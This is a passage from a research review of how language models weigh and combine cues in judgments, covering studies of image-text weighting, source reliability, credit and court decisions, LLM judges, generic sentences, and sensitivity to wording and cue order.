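The change would barely show in an overall fit. If house values have a standard deviation of $100,000 and Appraiser A is careful with half of the houses, one fixed pair of weights explains about 99.9 percent of the variance in the best estimates. This is because the two appraisals are usually close, and the weights make little difference when they are. Researchers who study reliability therefore make the cues disagree on purpose.

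### Images that disagree with text

People combine sight and touch much as the bank should combine appraisals, relying more on touch when an experimenter makes what they see less clear. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes this finding and tests whether six models that accept both images and text also shift how much they rely on each.

Each model estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line. An image showed the marker as a blob, with six levels of blur and visual noise. A sentence gave the position as an interval, with six widths from an exact value to a range of 0.5. In the critical trials, the image and the sentence disagreed by 0.05 or 0.10, so the model's answers showed how much weight it gave to each. The researchers calculated the ideal weight from the width of the interval and the model's errors when it had only the image.

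They then plotted the weight each model gave the image against the ideal weight for all 36 combinations of blur and interval width. A slope of 1 would mean that the model changed its weights as much as it should, and a slope of 0 would mean that it never changed them. The six models' slopes ranged from 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal to 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B. If the ideal weight rose by 0.4, Phi's weight would rise by about 0.04 and Qwen's by about 0.33.

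Every model showed the interaction that the task calls for, but some showed very little of it. The exact slopes depend on how one reads the sentence. The ideal above assumes that the marker is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval. If errors instead follow a bell curve centered on the middle of the interval, the slopes range from 0.23 to 0.99. Five models that weren't told to combine the two sources still showed the pattern, with slopes between 0.21 and 0.71. The pattern depended on a readable image, however. Without the ruler, five models gave the image almost no weight, which was less than they should have given it.

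The average weights also hide differences between individual answers. Depending on the model, 39 to 78 percent of answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. A model that gave the image an average weight of 0.3 had often copied the text in most trials and read the image in the rest. Switching like this is much less accurate than blending the two. If the bank used careful Appraiser A's figure for 80 percent of houses and Appraiser B's for the other 20 percent, its average weights would be ideal, but the variance of its errors would be twice as large as with blending and 60 percent larger than if it always used A's figure.

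Another of Xie and Alanwar's experiments tested models on images where an object's color conflicted with the color the model associates with its name. They recolored objects in photographs, for example making a banana purple, and gradually removed the color from the picture. They then asked for the color of either "the banana" or "the object" inside a box. At full color, naming the banana lowered the probability of the answer "purple" by 0.04 to 0.09, depending on the model.

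Fading the picture strengthened this effect when it is measured as a proportion, but not clearly when it is measured in probability points. At intermediate levels of fading, the name lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.02 to 0.09, which was no more than with the full color. But fading also lowered that probability, so in five of the six models the name removed a growing share of it. The share was 6 to 12 percent with the full color and reached 10 to 36 percent as the picture faded.

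### Sources with good and bad records

*What Counts as Evidence*, from October 2026, tested reliability with text alone. Its scenarios describe small disputes, such as one over which cabinet holds a binder. In one test, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else.

A source's record doesn't favor either cabinet by itself. It can affect a choice only by changing how much weight the source's report gets, so any effect of the exchange is an interaction. The table shows how much the exchange changed the models' choices in the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, and how often the models identified the source with the better record when asked directly.

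| Model | Change in choices (percentage points) | Identified the better source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 percent |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88 | 100 percent |
| Grok 4.3 | 73 | 100 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 | 99 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 100 percent |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 99.5 percent |

GPT-6 Sol chose the more reliable source every time, which is the right policy because the two reports were otherwise equally good. Qwen3.8-27B made the same choices whichever source had the better record. The interaction can therefore be as large as the scale allows or completely absent, even among models that can all identify the more reliable source.

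Some models that lacked the interaction under one prompt showed it under another. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of exchanging the records rose from 1 to 26 points when the prompt restated the relevant facts just before the question. Listing the same facts by source made no further difference, but a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to 64 points. The rule favored neither answer and called for considering each source's past reliability, among other things. With the same changes, the effect for Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point.

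### Independent reports from poor sources

The study also varied three cues in a factorial design: whether both sources had good records or chance-level ones, whether the current evidence identified the object fully or only partly, and whether the two reports came from separate observations or a single shared one. The researchers measured how each change affected the percentage of choices for one of the two possible answers.

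Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 showed large interactions between the sources' records and the independence of their reports, in opposite directions:

| Model | Effect of separate observations when records were at chance level | Effect when records were good | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74 points | 36 points | −38 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 5 points | 32 points | +27 points |

Probability theory supports Grok's pattern. If a source is right with probability $p$ on a question with two possible answers, each independent report adds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ to the log-odds of the answer it supports. This amount is 1.95 for a source that is right seven times in eight and zero for one that is right half the time. A separate observation should therefore count for more when it comes from a more accurate source, and for nothing when the source is at chance. Eight earlier cases are too few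 to establish a source's accuracy exactly, which makes the ideal interaction smaller but does not reverse it in log-odds.

The interaction between cues in Claude's choices could still be partly an effect of the percentage scale. Suppose Claude chose the answer 20 percent of the time when the records were at chance level and the reports shared one observation. The published effects would imply about 63 percent with good records. With separate observations, they would imply 94 percent for chance-level records and 99 percent for good ones. In log-odds, good records would add 1.9 with a shared observation and 1.6 with separate ones, so the cues would hardly interact. If the lowest rate were 5 percent instead of 20, good records would add 2.8 with a shared observation and 0.3 with separate ones, which is a large interaction. The percentage-point effects alone don't show which case is correct.

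Claude's interaction is fairly stable across the scenarios, which covered 12 kinds of dispute written in ten formats, such as emails, logs and meeting minutes. Its confidence interval runs from −43 to −32 points. But the result does not generalize to GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, which had positive interactions of 7 and 10 points, or to the Qwen models, whose interactions were near zero.

Qwen3.5-9B provides stronger evidence for additive judgment than Qwen3.8-27B. Evidence quality and independence each changed Qwen3.5-9B's choices by more than 13 points, but the interaction between them was only 3 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. None of the three cues changed Qwen3.8-27B's choices by as much as 1 point on average, so another cue had hardly any effect to modify. The earlier finding that interaction terms barely improved the prediction of new choices came entirely from Qwen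 models, so it doesn't apply to Claude or Grok, which had the largest interactions.

### Treats and replacements

The task in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans*, the September 2026 study of choices between standard and premium products, sets a less definite standard. Premium choices rose when the purchase was described as a treat. This effect could be additive, because the description might make the premium product more attractive by the same amount at every price. The theory behind the study also predicts an interaction, in which the description changes the weights of price and quality.

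To separate the two, the researchers varied the premium product's price in ten steps, up to double the original, and its described quality in five. They fitted a regression to the log-odds $\ell$ of choosing the premium product. Without its control variables, it is

$$\ell = b_0 + b_H H + b_R \ln r + b_{HR} H \ln r$$

Here $H$ is 1 if the prompt presents the purchase as a treat and 0 if it presents it as practical. The variable $r$ is the factor by which the researchers multiplied the premium price in the price experiment, and the ratio of the two products' quality scores in the quality experiment. The coefficient $b_H$ is the additive part of the context's effect, and $b_{HR}$ is the interaction. The theory predicts a positive $b_{HR}$ in both experiments, because less sensitivity to price makes a negative slope flatter and more sensitivity to quality makes a positive slope steeper.

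The two predictions were both met about as often as expected by chance. Of the five contexts, a specialty shop's page, compared with a marketplace page sorted by price, produced both predicted changes in the most models, six of ten. Describing the purchase as an upgrade instead of a replacement produced both changes in none of the models.

When only one prediction held, the context had made the model more sensitive to both price and quality, or less sensitive to both. This looks more like a change in how decisively the model responds than a shift of attention from price to quality. The count may also be too strict a test of the theory, which concerns the ratio of the two sensitivities. If sensitivity to quality rises by 30 percent and sensitivity to price by 10 percent, the buyer will pay more for an improvement in quality, as predicted, but this result counts as a partial failure.

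Each model answered 16,000 price questions and 8,000 quality questions for each type of context, enough to make even small interactions statistically significant. The average effects of price and quality were much more consistent than the interactions. Doubling the premium product's relative price lowered premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised them by 44 points. Every model tested responded to both changes in the expected direction.

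The context also had a larger effect when a model was nearly indifferent between the products without it. The researchers found this pattern in log-odds as well as in choice percentages, so the context's effect depended on the products being compared. The same shift in log-odds for every pair of products would have produced the pattern only in the percentages. The effect also peaked for products midway between practical and pleasurable, but the researchers measured this peak only in choice rates, so that scale could explain some of it.

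When the prompt explicitly told four Qwen models to think about either the experience of using the product or the practical details of buying it, all four showed both predicted changes, but only if they wrote out their reasoning first. In the other contexts, written reasoning had no consistent effect on the price and quality weights.

Some change in the weights would be reasonable, since a shopper who mentions a treat may care more than usual about quality. The effect of a gift card is harder to justify. The prompts made clear that the shopper would keep any unspent balance, just as with a checking account, yet the models chose the premium product 36 percent more often when the shopper paid with the card.

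## Regressions on real cases and existing texts

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the cases themselves. A bank could instead take last year's loan files, have its language model score them, and regress the scores on the facts in the files. The applicants would have realistic combinations of income, debt and savings, and the bank could compare the model's weights with the weights implied by its own past decisions.

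But the bank would lose control over the cues. In real files the cues correlate, the model may use facts that nobody recorded as cues, and someone has to turn the text into cue values.

Correlated cues make weights less precise and can make curvature look like an interaction. Suppose a model's score depends only on income, and each extra thousand dollars adds less than the one before. If income and savings correlate at 0.8 and both follow bell curves, the square of income correlates at 0.88 with the product of income and savings. A regression that includes the product but not the square will show an interaction, even though savings don't affect the score.

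Researchers often use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, to stabilize imprecise weight estimates. This also spreads weight across correlated cues. Suppose one judge uses only income, another uses only savings, and the two cues correlate at 0.9. With a penalty equal to a tenth of each cue's variance, the first judge's weights are estimated as 0.725 and 0.225 instead of 1 and 0, and the second judge's are the reverse. The cosine similarity between the two judges' weights rises from 0 to 0.57, so the judges look more alike than they are.

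### A court's decisions

Weller and Barkett used ridge regression to compare language models with two organizations, one of which was the European Court of Human Rights. They took 1,000 of the court's decisions under Article 6, which guarantees a fair trial, half of which had found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded the cases on 45 yes-or-no cues about matters such as delay and legal counsel. Ten models then received a structured profile of each case and made their own decisions. The table shows the cosine between each model's regression weights and the court's.

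| Model | Cosine with the court's weights |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.71 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 |

Models with higher cosines also agreed with the court more often. Across the ten models and three kinds of prompt, the cosine and the accuracy correlated at 0.85.

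The court's own weights describe its policy only roughly. Given a random violation and a random non-violation, the regression scores the violation higher 71 percent of the time (this is the AUC, and guessing gives 50 percent). The errors could come from uncoded cues, interactions between cues, coding errors or inconsistency among the judges.

GPT-5.4-mini coded the cues and also came closest to the court, so its coding may have favored it. This would be a serious problem if the models had judged from the full facts, because whenever another model responded to a delay that GPT-5.4-mini had not coded, the regression would treat that response as noise. If the profiles contained only the coded cues, most of this advantage disappears, because every model received the same information.

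The court, however, did not base its decisions on GPT-5.4-mini's codes. If the coder often missed a certain kind of delay, the court's captured weight on delay would be too low, and all ten models would be compared with a distorted target. The coder might also have marked a delay as excessive because the case as a whole looked like a violation, in which case its own verdict would have influenced the cues.

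Grok, from a different company, nearly tied with the coder, while GPT-5.4-nano, from the coder's family, came last. So the coding can't easily explain the gap between 0.84 and −0.21, but it could have decided the order of the top models. Having lawyers or another model recode a few hundred cases would show how much the weights depend on the coder.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) notes another drawback of court records. Judges write them after reaching a verdict, so the facts are already filtered and sound more conclusive than they did at the trial.

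Weller and Barkett also tried to change the models' weights. In one version of the prompt, they described the court's cues as strong, moderate or weak indicators, according to the fitted weights. This moved eight of the ten models toward the court, three of them significantly. GPT-5.4-nano rose from −0.21 to about 0.70, Claude Haiku from −0.06 to 0.63, and Minimax from 0.59 to 0.77. In another version, they told each model how its weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. Claude Haiku improved by about as much as before, but Grok fell from 0.84 to 0.50.

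A captured weight therefore describes a model under a particular prompt. The guidance may also have changed how the models combined cues. A list of strong and weak indicators resembles a weighted sum, so a model that follows the list could combine cues more additively, and comparing linear weights would not reveal this change.

### A bank's credit ratings

The other organization was a German bank. Weller and Barkett gave five models 1,000 credit applications with 20 cues each, from a data set published in 1994. They analyzed 600 of the applications, half rated good and half bad. The last column of the table shows how well a regression on the cues predicted each model's own ratings of new applicants.

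| Model | Cosine with the bank's weights | Cosine after guidance | Applicants rated good | Agreement with the bank | AUC for the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 9.2 percent | 53.5 percent | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 0.21 | 68.0 percent | 48.3 percent | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.25 | −0.06 | 50.5 percent | 44.2 percent | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 0.08 | 37.5 percent | 48.8 percent | 0.94 |
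| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 5.5 percent | 52.5 percent | 0.93 |

A weighted sum predicts the models' judgments well, but their policies had almost nothing in common with the bank's. A regression on the bank's ratings reached 71.5 percent accuracy, while the models agreed with the bank about as often as a coin toss would.

The high AUCs are weaker evidence of additive judgment than they look, because AUC measures only whether the regression ranks the cases correctly. For the judge who approves only applicants with both a steady job and a clean record, a weighted sum gives its highest score to exactly those applicants. Its AUC is therefore 1, although it explains only 67 percent of the variance in the decisions. The AUCs make it unlikely that the models relied heavily on rules like document matching, where a sum does no better than chance, but they don't rule out a policy that requires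 two things at once.

Some of the cosines are also imprecise. DeepSeek rated only 33 of the 600 applicants as good, which is very few for estimating weights on 20 cues. Weller and Barkett treat the bank's ratings as its decisions. If the ratings instead record how the loans turned out, the regression on them describes the criterion side of the lens model, and the low cosines mean that the models misjudged the risk.

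Telling the models the bank's weights helped much less than it had with the court. Asking them to correct themselves had little effect on four of the models, but Grok rated 99.5 percent of applicants as good after it was told that it approved fewer than the bank's historical 70 percent.

The bank's policy included cues that discrimination law now restricts. Personal status and sex had a relative weight of 0.16 and foreign-worker status 0.13, about as much as time in the current job (0.17). The models' average weights on these two cues were 0.08 and 0.11. After the guidance, the models' weights on the checking account, the length of the loan and its amount roughly doubled or tripled. The weight on foreign-worker status fell in four models and stayed the same in Grok, while the average weight on personal status and sex barely changed.

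Weller and Barkett think the models may have resisted discriminatory cues, but they can't yet distinguish this from a general difficulty in adopting someone else's policy. The fairest test would compare the protected cues with job tenure, property and housing, which mattered to the bank about as much. If the models adopted the bank's weights for those three cues but not for the protected ones, resistance would be the better explanation. Because the weights are relative, a rise in the weights of some cues slightly lowers the others, even if the model treats those other cues as before.

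The models also labeled how important each cue was in each case. Claude Haiku labeled foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8 percent of cases, but the cue's captured weight was 0.15 without the guidance and 0.03 with it. Both measures can be right, because if nearly all applicants have the same status, it could matter in every case and still explain few of the differences between them.

Weller and Barkett acknowledge that a linear policy can't express interactions, so these are absent from their cosines.

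### Reading answers and weighing them

Texts written for other purposes don't come with a list of cues, so in *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the judging models code the texts themselves. They asked 21 language models to choose the better of two answers to the same question, for 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public collections. Separately, each model compared the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. This allowed the researchers to test whether the models disagreed because they judged the attributes differently or because they weighed them differently.

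The judges agreed much more about the attributes than about the winner:

| Judges and answers | Agreement on the winner | Agreement on attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 models, all pairs | 74.0 percent | 88.2 percent |
| 21 models, 11,524 disputed pairs | 49.8 percent | 84.3 percent |
| 7 people, 23 selected pairs | 62.1 percent | 92.3 percent |

Cao and colleagues excluded two models that mostly favored whichever answer came second, then compared the other 19 judges in pairs. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 percent of the attributes. In one example, eight judges preferred a cautious answer about home workouts and 11 preferred a list of exercises. All 19 found the list more specific, and the 18 with a consistent view on insight found the cautious answer more insightful.

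Part of this agreement comes from how the researchers selected the comparisons. They asked about every attribute twice, with the answers in both orders, and counted a comparison only if each judge gave the same definite reply both times. When two judges had chosen different winners, only 22 percent of the comparisons met this condition. The judges chose the winner only once, so the researchers could not filter those choices this way. When the researchers used only one reply per attribute, the judges agreed on attributes 76.5 percent of the time and on the winner 76.7 percent of the time.

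The judges also agreed less on some of the attributes that mattered most. Among all 21 judges, those that chose different winners agreed on which final answer was more correct in 66.0 percent of the comparisons that passed the filter, and on factual accuracy in 64.2 percent. In some cases, then, judges that disagreed about the winner also disagreed about the facts.

Cao and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to each judge's choices, with one weight per attribute. The regressions correctly predicted 82.2 percent of new choices on average, with a range of 72 to 87 percent across judges. To check the reliability of the weights, they split the pairs in half, fitted each half separately and correlated the two sets of weights. After a correction for the smaller samples, the correlations were between 0.911 and 0.986.

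Weights from different judges correlated at only 0.61. In a simulation where all judges had the same true weights, the average correlation was 0.94. Estimation error therefore can't explain the difference, which means the judges weighed the attributes differently.

A judge that prefers an answer might also rate it more favorably on every attribute, which would make its choices look more predictable than they are. Replacing each judge's readings with the majority reading lowered accuracy from 82.2 to only 82.0 percent, so a bias peculiar to one judge explains little of the fit. A bias they all share could still contribute.

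The high reliability depends on pooling the collections. Within single collections, the split-half figures ranged from 0.19 to 0.78. Pooling may also hide interactions between an attribute and the type of question. In one collection, the longer answer matched the reference label 79 percent of the time, and in another only 27 percent. If the judges' weight on length also varied between collections, the pooled weight would average over those differences.

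Reliable weights don't show that a judge adds up the attributes, because a judge who requires both a steady job and a clean record would also produce nearly the same linear weights in any two large samples. Neither the main analysis nor the appendices compare the regressions with a nonlinear model of the judges' choices. Cao and colleagues say the judges may use interactions or weight the attributes differently depending on the question, and they suggest models that allow for this as a next step.

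It is also unclear how much those models could add, because the researchers never asked for the same overall choice twice. If a judge repeated its choice 90 percent of the time, a perfect model of its policy could predict about 95 percent of its choices. That is 12 or 13 points more than the additive model predicts, and interactions, missing attributes and differences in degree could account for the gap. If the judge repeated its choice only 71 percent of the time, the additive model would already predict as well as any model could.

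The closest thing to a flexible alternative is an experiment in which Cao and colleagues tried to match outside reference labels. They either fitted new attribute weights to the labels or fine-tuned the language model on them with LoRA, which trains only a small number of parameters. When both methods used all the labels, fine-tuning did better than the new weights for three of four judges, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, and worse for the fourth, by 3.6. Fixed weights may have missed trade-offs that vary with the question. But fine-tuning can also change how a model reads the attributes, so the result is weak evidence about interactions in the judges' original policies.

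### An interaction in generic sentences

People accept the sentence "Lions have manes" but not "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. In 2022 Soo Hyun Ryu and colleagues explained such judgments with two cues. Prevalence, $P$, is how common the property is within the kind, from 0 to 100. Distinctiveness, $C$, is how strongly the property points to that kind and not to similar ones, from −3 to 3. (Their own term for it is cue validity.) For sentences that describe a feature, people's acceptance $A$ on a scale from −3 to 3 followed this rule:

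$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01PC$$

Because the product term is negative, distinctiveness matters most for rare properties. Each point of distinctiveness adds 1.06 to acceptance at a prevalence of 10, but only 0.26 at a prevalence of 90. This is why people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria", although few mosquitoes do.

*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models for the same interaction, using 64 sentences from the human study and 582 naturally occurring ones. Each model rated every sentence for acceptability and for both cues. The researchers also repeated the regressions with less noisy cue ratings, averaged over people or over similar models.

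| Sentences | Source of the cue ratings | Models with a negative interaction | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 from the human study | The model itself | 8 of 12 | 1 |
| 64 from the human study | Average over people | 12 of 12 | 2 |
| 582 naturally occurring | The model itself | 11 of 12 | 4 |
| 582 naturally occurring | Average over similar models | 12 of 12 | 7 |

Of the 48 estimates, 43 had the same sign as the human interaction, and 14 were significant. None was significantly positive. The estimates are not independent, because each model appears four times and all the models judged the same sentences.

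Noisy cue ratings can hide an interaction, and averaging several ratings of each cue reduces this problem. Suppose each rating has a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of its variance is noise, and the two cues are unrelated. In a regression on standardized ratings, the effect of each cue shrinks to $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 71 percent, of its true size. The interaction shrinks to 50 percent because it is affected by the noise in both cues. Averaging six equally good ratings raises the reliability to 0.86, which brings the separate effects back to 93 percent of their true size and the interaction to 86 percent.

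On the naturally occurring sentences, averaging strengthened the interaction in five of the six smaller models (7 to 9 billion parameters). In Qwen3-8B, it grew from a nonsignificant −0.02 to a significant −0.10. The interactions of the larger models changed less consistently, perhaps because their own ratings were already steadier.

Noise probably doesn't explain the whole fivefold increase, which is much larger than this arithmetic predicts for moderately reliable ratings. Averaging also replaces a model's own beliefs with those of other models. If a model wrongly thinks that few ducks lay eggs, its own rating is the right cue for its policy. A cleaner test would reduce the noise in each model's own ratings by using several wordings, or by averaging the possible answers weighted by their probabilities. Repeating the same prompt would help little with the smaller models, because they picked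 the most likely token at each step and would give nearly the same answer again.

The top of the rating scale is a more serious problem, because it can create a negative interaction even if the underlying rule is additive. Abassy and colleagues checked this with an ordinal regression on the models' own ratings of the naturally occurring sentences. Only one of the twelve interactions was significant, compared with four in the linear regressions, and seven were zero or slightly positive. The evidence for a humanlike interaction is much weaker once the regression allows for the top of the scale. The researchers did not run this check on the averaged ratings, which had given the clearest results.

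Adding the interaction improved predictions of new sentences for only one model on the small set and three on the large one, by at most 2 percent of the variance. The models also showed no reliable sign of two interactions that other theories predict, in which prevalence matters less for striking properties and for properties characteristic of the kind.

Omitted cues mattered much more. On the sentences from the human study, prevalence and distinctiveness together explained 3 to 42 percent of the variance in a model's ratings, compared with 55 percent for people. Adding the model's rating of the sentence's factual accuracy often doubled the explained variance on the naturally occurring sentences. But this rating is nearly a second version of the judgment, so it reveals less about the policy than a fact about lions or ducks would.

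### Emotion and remorse in simulated trials

Wu's study of simulated jurors falls between an experiment and a study of existing texts. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 criminal cases, each with two alternative defendants and a courtroom statement for each defendant, and a practicing lawyer checked the cases. Twenty language models then played 12 jurors with different political views and gave verdicts with and without the statement. The lawyer rated each statement's emotional force, $p$, and remorse, $q$, from 1 to 5 after it was written, so these cues could correlate with anything else in the text.

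Wu first regressed the drop in the severity of the verdict on three terms:

$$\text{drop in severity} = b_0 + b_1p + b_2q + b_3M$$

Here $M$ is the fit between the juror's and the defendant's backgrounds. It was the most consistent predictor, and most models became more lenient when the backgrounds matched. The effects of emotion and remorse differed in direction across models.

$M$ is the product of the juror's political score and a score for the political leaning of people likely to sympathize with the defendant. The regression looks additive because it counts this interaction as a single cue, as the freelancer study does with the mismatch between remote and on-site work. The regression also leaves out the two separate scores. If the defendants' scores averaged 2, for example, $M$ would partly measure twice the juror's own politics, and a general difference between liberal and conservative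 jurors could look like an effect of matching backgrounds.

Wu's second regression added all the products of $p$, $q$ and $M$. The interaction between emotion and remorse was significant in eight of the 20 models and positive in all eight, meaning that emotional statements helped the defendant more, or hurt less, when they also expressed remorse. The product of all three terms was not significant in any model.

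Wu concludes that emotion or remorse can backfire in isolation, because their separate coefficients were mostly negative. But in a regression with product terms, the coefficient of emotion is its effect when remorse is zero, and the scale starts at 1, so the effect at realistic levels has to be calculated. GPT-5.5 had the largest interaction. If the ratings are unrelated and spread evenly from 1 to 5, and $M$ is zero, emotion makes its verdict harsher when remorse is below about 2.7 and more lenient when it is above. If the ratings run only from 3 to 5, the change comes at about 3.4. Both reversals fall within the scale, and no rescaling of severity that preserves its order could remove them.

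This result is less certain because twelve jurors judged each statement, so their verdicts are not independent evidence about its emotion or remorse. If the changes in their verdicts correlated at 0.2, the correct standard errors would be about 1.8 times those from a regression that ignored the correlation, and several of the eight interactions could lose significance.

The regression also leaves out the strength of the legal defense. Wu gave 25 of the cases to 12 laypeople, and those who became more lenient after the statement mostly said it had shown them a valid justification. If the statements with both emotion and remorse also tended to contain the best defenses, the defenses could explain part of the interaction. A researcher could separate the two by writing four versions of each statement (with emotion, with remorse, with both and with neither) and keeping the defense the same.

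## Consistency across repeated runs, wordings and orders

All the weights in these studies come from particular prompts. If the bank rewrites its instructions or lists savings before income, the same applicant may get a different score. Answers can be inconsistent in three ways. Repeat variation is a change in the answer when the prompt is identical. A wording effect is a change when the cues are the same but the words around them differ. An order effect is a change when only the order of the cues differs.

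Variation between repeated runs of the same prompt makes the captured weights less precise, and more runs reduce this problem. Changes in wording or order can alter the weights themselves, and detecting these effects requires running different versions of the prompt.

### Why a repeatable model can still be unstable

Suppose a model's log-odds of approving an applicant are $L$. The temperature setting, $T$, controls how random the choice is:

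$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L/T}}$$

A borderline applicant might have an $L$ of 0.1 with one wording and −0.1 with another. At a temperature of 1, the model approves this applicant 52 percent of the time with the first wording and 48 percent with the second. As the temperature approaches zero, these rates go to 100 and 0 percent. Lowering the temperature therefore removes the variation between repeated runs but makes the difference between wordings as large as possible.

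A model that judges other models' answers can be consistent across repeated runs but still sensitive to the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested such judges by repeating runs and by swapping the two answers. On one set of answer pairs, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same reliability across repeated runs, 0.979 and 0.978, but the swap changed 36.7 percent of Qwen's verdicts and only 2.0 percent of Gemini's. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent across runs even though every swap would change its verdict. The low variation across repeated runs in the freelancer study likewise doesn't show whether the judgments would hold under other wordings.

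Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove even the variation between repeated runs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models that score essays. Using a temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38 to 100 percent of the variation between repeats, depending on the model, and the rest remained at a temperature of zero. The models' average severity hardly depended on the temperature, so lowering it didn't correct a model that was too harsh.

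### The same facts in other words

In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of a question changes models' verdicts on 138 insurance disputes. In one dispute, a driver's policy covers damage to the car and its accessories, and a minor accident damages the GPS device inside. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss, using nine question formats. Some reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, some asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, and two offered lettered options. They took the verdicts from the probabilities of the first word of the answer, so random sampling did not affect them.

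Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict in all nine formats, about as many as the eight expected from coin flips. The models weren't answering at random, though. A model that answered "yes" to every question and always chose option A would give five verdicts for coverage and four against on every dispute. One small Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes. GPT-4 was much more consistent, giving the same verdict in at least seven formats on 125 disputes.

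Changing the question format affected more than the overall rate of "covered" verdicts. When the question was a plain yes or no, the largest Llama model trained to follow instructions gave a higher probability of coverage when a larger share of people thought the loss was covered. In one other format, the relation was negative. A regression on the facts of the disputes could therefore give the same cue opposite signs in two formats. All 15 models are old and none reasons before answering, so the problem may be much larger or smaller in current models.

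In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) had ten newer models judge moral dilemmas in many equivalent forms, at a temperature of 1. When the models rated how acceptable an action was, variation between repeated runs typically made up only 9.8 percent of the variance across forms, and differences between the forms produced the rest.

Huang also asked the models both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, listing "yes" first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the rest. This separates a preference for a word from a preference for a position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning was strongly biased toward "no" (0.70 out of a maximum of 1) and less strongly toward whichever answer came last (0.21). It therefore tended to deny both approving and opposing the same action. With extended reasoning, the combined bias fell from 0.91 to about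 0.2. Other models had different biases, so no single correction would work for all of them.

Formats that include "not" or "disagree" are unusually hard. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, used ordinary changes of style instead. Two models rewrote real complaints about American financial companies in 36 styles, which suggested writers of different ages, regions, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. One of them, Jev, returns a probability for each remedy, which allowed Priest to compare several kinds of instability on one scale:

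| What changed | Probability that moved between remedies |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same text scored again) | 2.1 points |
| Answer options in reverse order | 5.8 points |
| Same style, rewritten by the other model | 9.1 points |

The implied writer made almost no further difference. Rewrites in different styles by the two models were 9.2 points apart.

Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 3.8 percent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3 percent with GPT-5-mini. These rates look low partly because the models seldom awarded money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it for 8.6 percent of the texts, and two random decisions at that rate would differ only 16 percent of the time. Across all 36 styles, 14.6 percent of complaints got money in some versions but not others with GPT-4o-mini, and 22.9 percent did with GPT-5-mini.

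Some of these differences may have occurred even without rewording. GPT-4o-mini ran at a temperature of zero, but 2.8 percent of its decisions among the three remedies changed when Priest later resubmitted identical texts. Changes to the facts in the rewrites are a less likely explanation. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites for changes that could matter, and one flagged 3.3 percent while the other flagged 11.7 percent. With the flagged versions excluded, GPT-4o-mini's decisions about money still differed 94 percent as often as before.

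Wording mattered far less than the facts did. GPT-4o-mini's rate of monetary awards was 91.5 percentage points higher when there was a documented bank error than when the problem was the customer's own fault. An auditor could therefore estimate the main weights from one version of each complaint but still be unable to predict what a borderline customer would get.

### Why an order effect is configural

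Suppose a model scores applicants on income and savings, each on a scale from 0 to 100. It gives whichever cue comes first a weight of 0.6 and the other a weight of 0.3. An applicant with an income of 80 and savings of 20 scores 54 if income comes first and 36 if savings come first.

A regression that ignores the order gives both cues a weight of 0.45, which is wrong for every prompt the model received. The correct formula needs a product. If $I$ is income, $V$ is savings, and $P$ is 1 when income comes first and −1 when it comes last, then

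$$J = 0.45(I + V) + 0.15P(I - V)$$

Position is another cue, and the effect of income depends on it. If the two cues are independent and vary equally, the regression without the product term still explains 90 percent of the variance. The order effect also disappears for an applicant who scores 50 on both cues, so a researcher should look for it in cases where the cues differ. If the order never varies, the policy is a plain weighted sum and a researcher cannot detect the interaction from the scores.

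In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. They asked the models to rate the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. In half of the trials, the model also gave an interim rating after the first passage. Each model made 720 final ratings, which the researchers compared with 715 ratings from 120 people, including professional judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and people with no legal training.

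| Who rated | Interim rating | Innocent evidence last | Guilty evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
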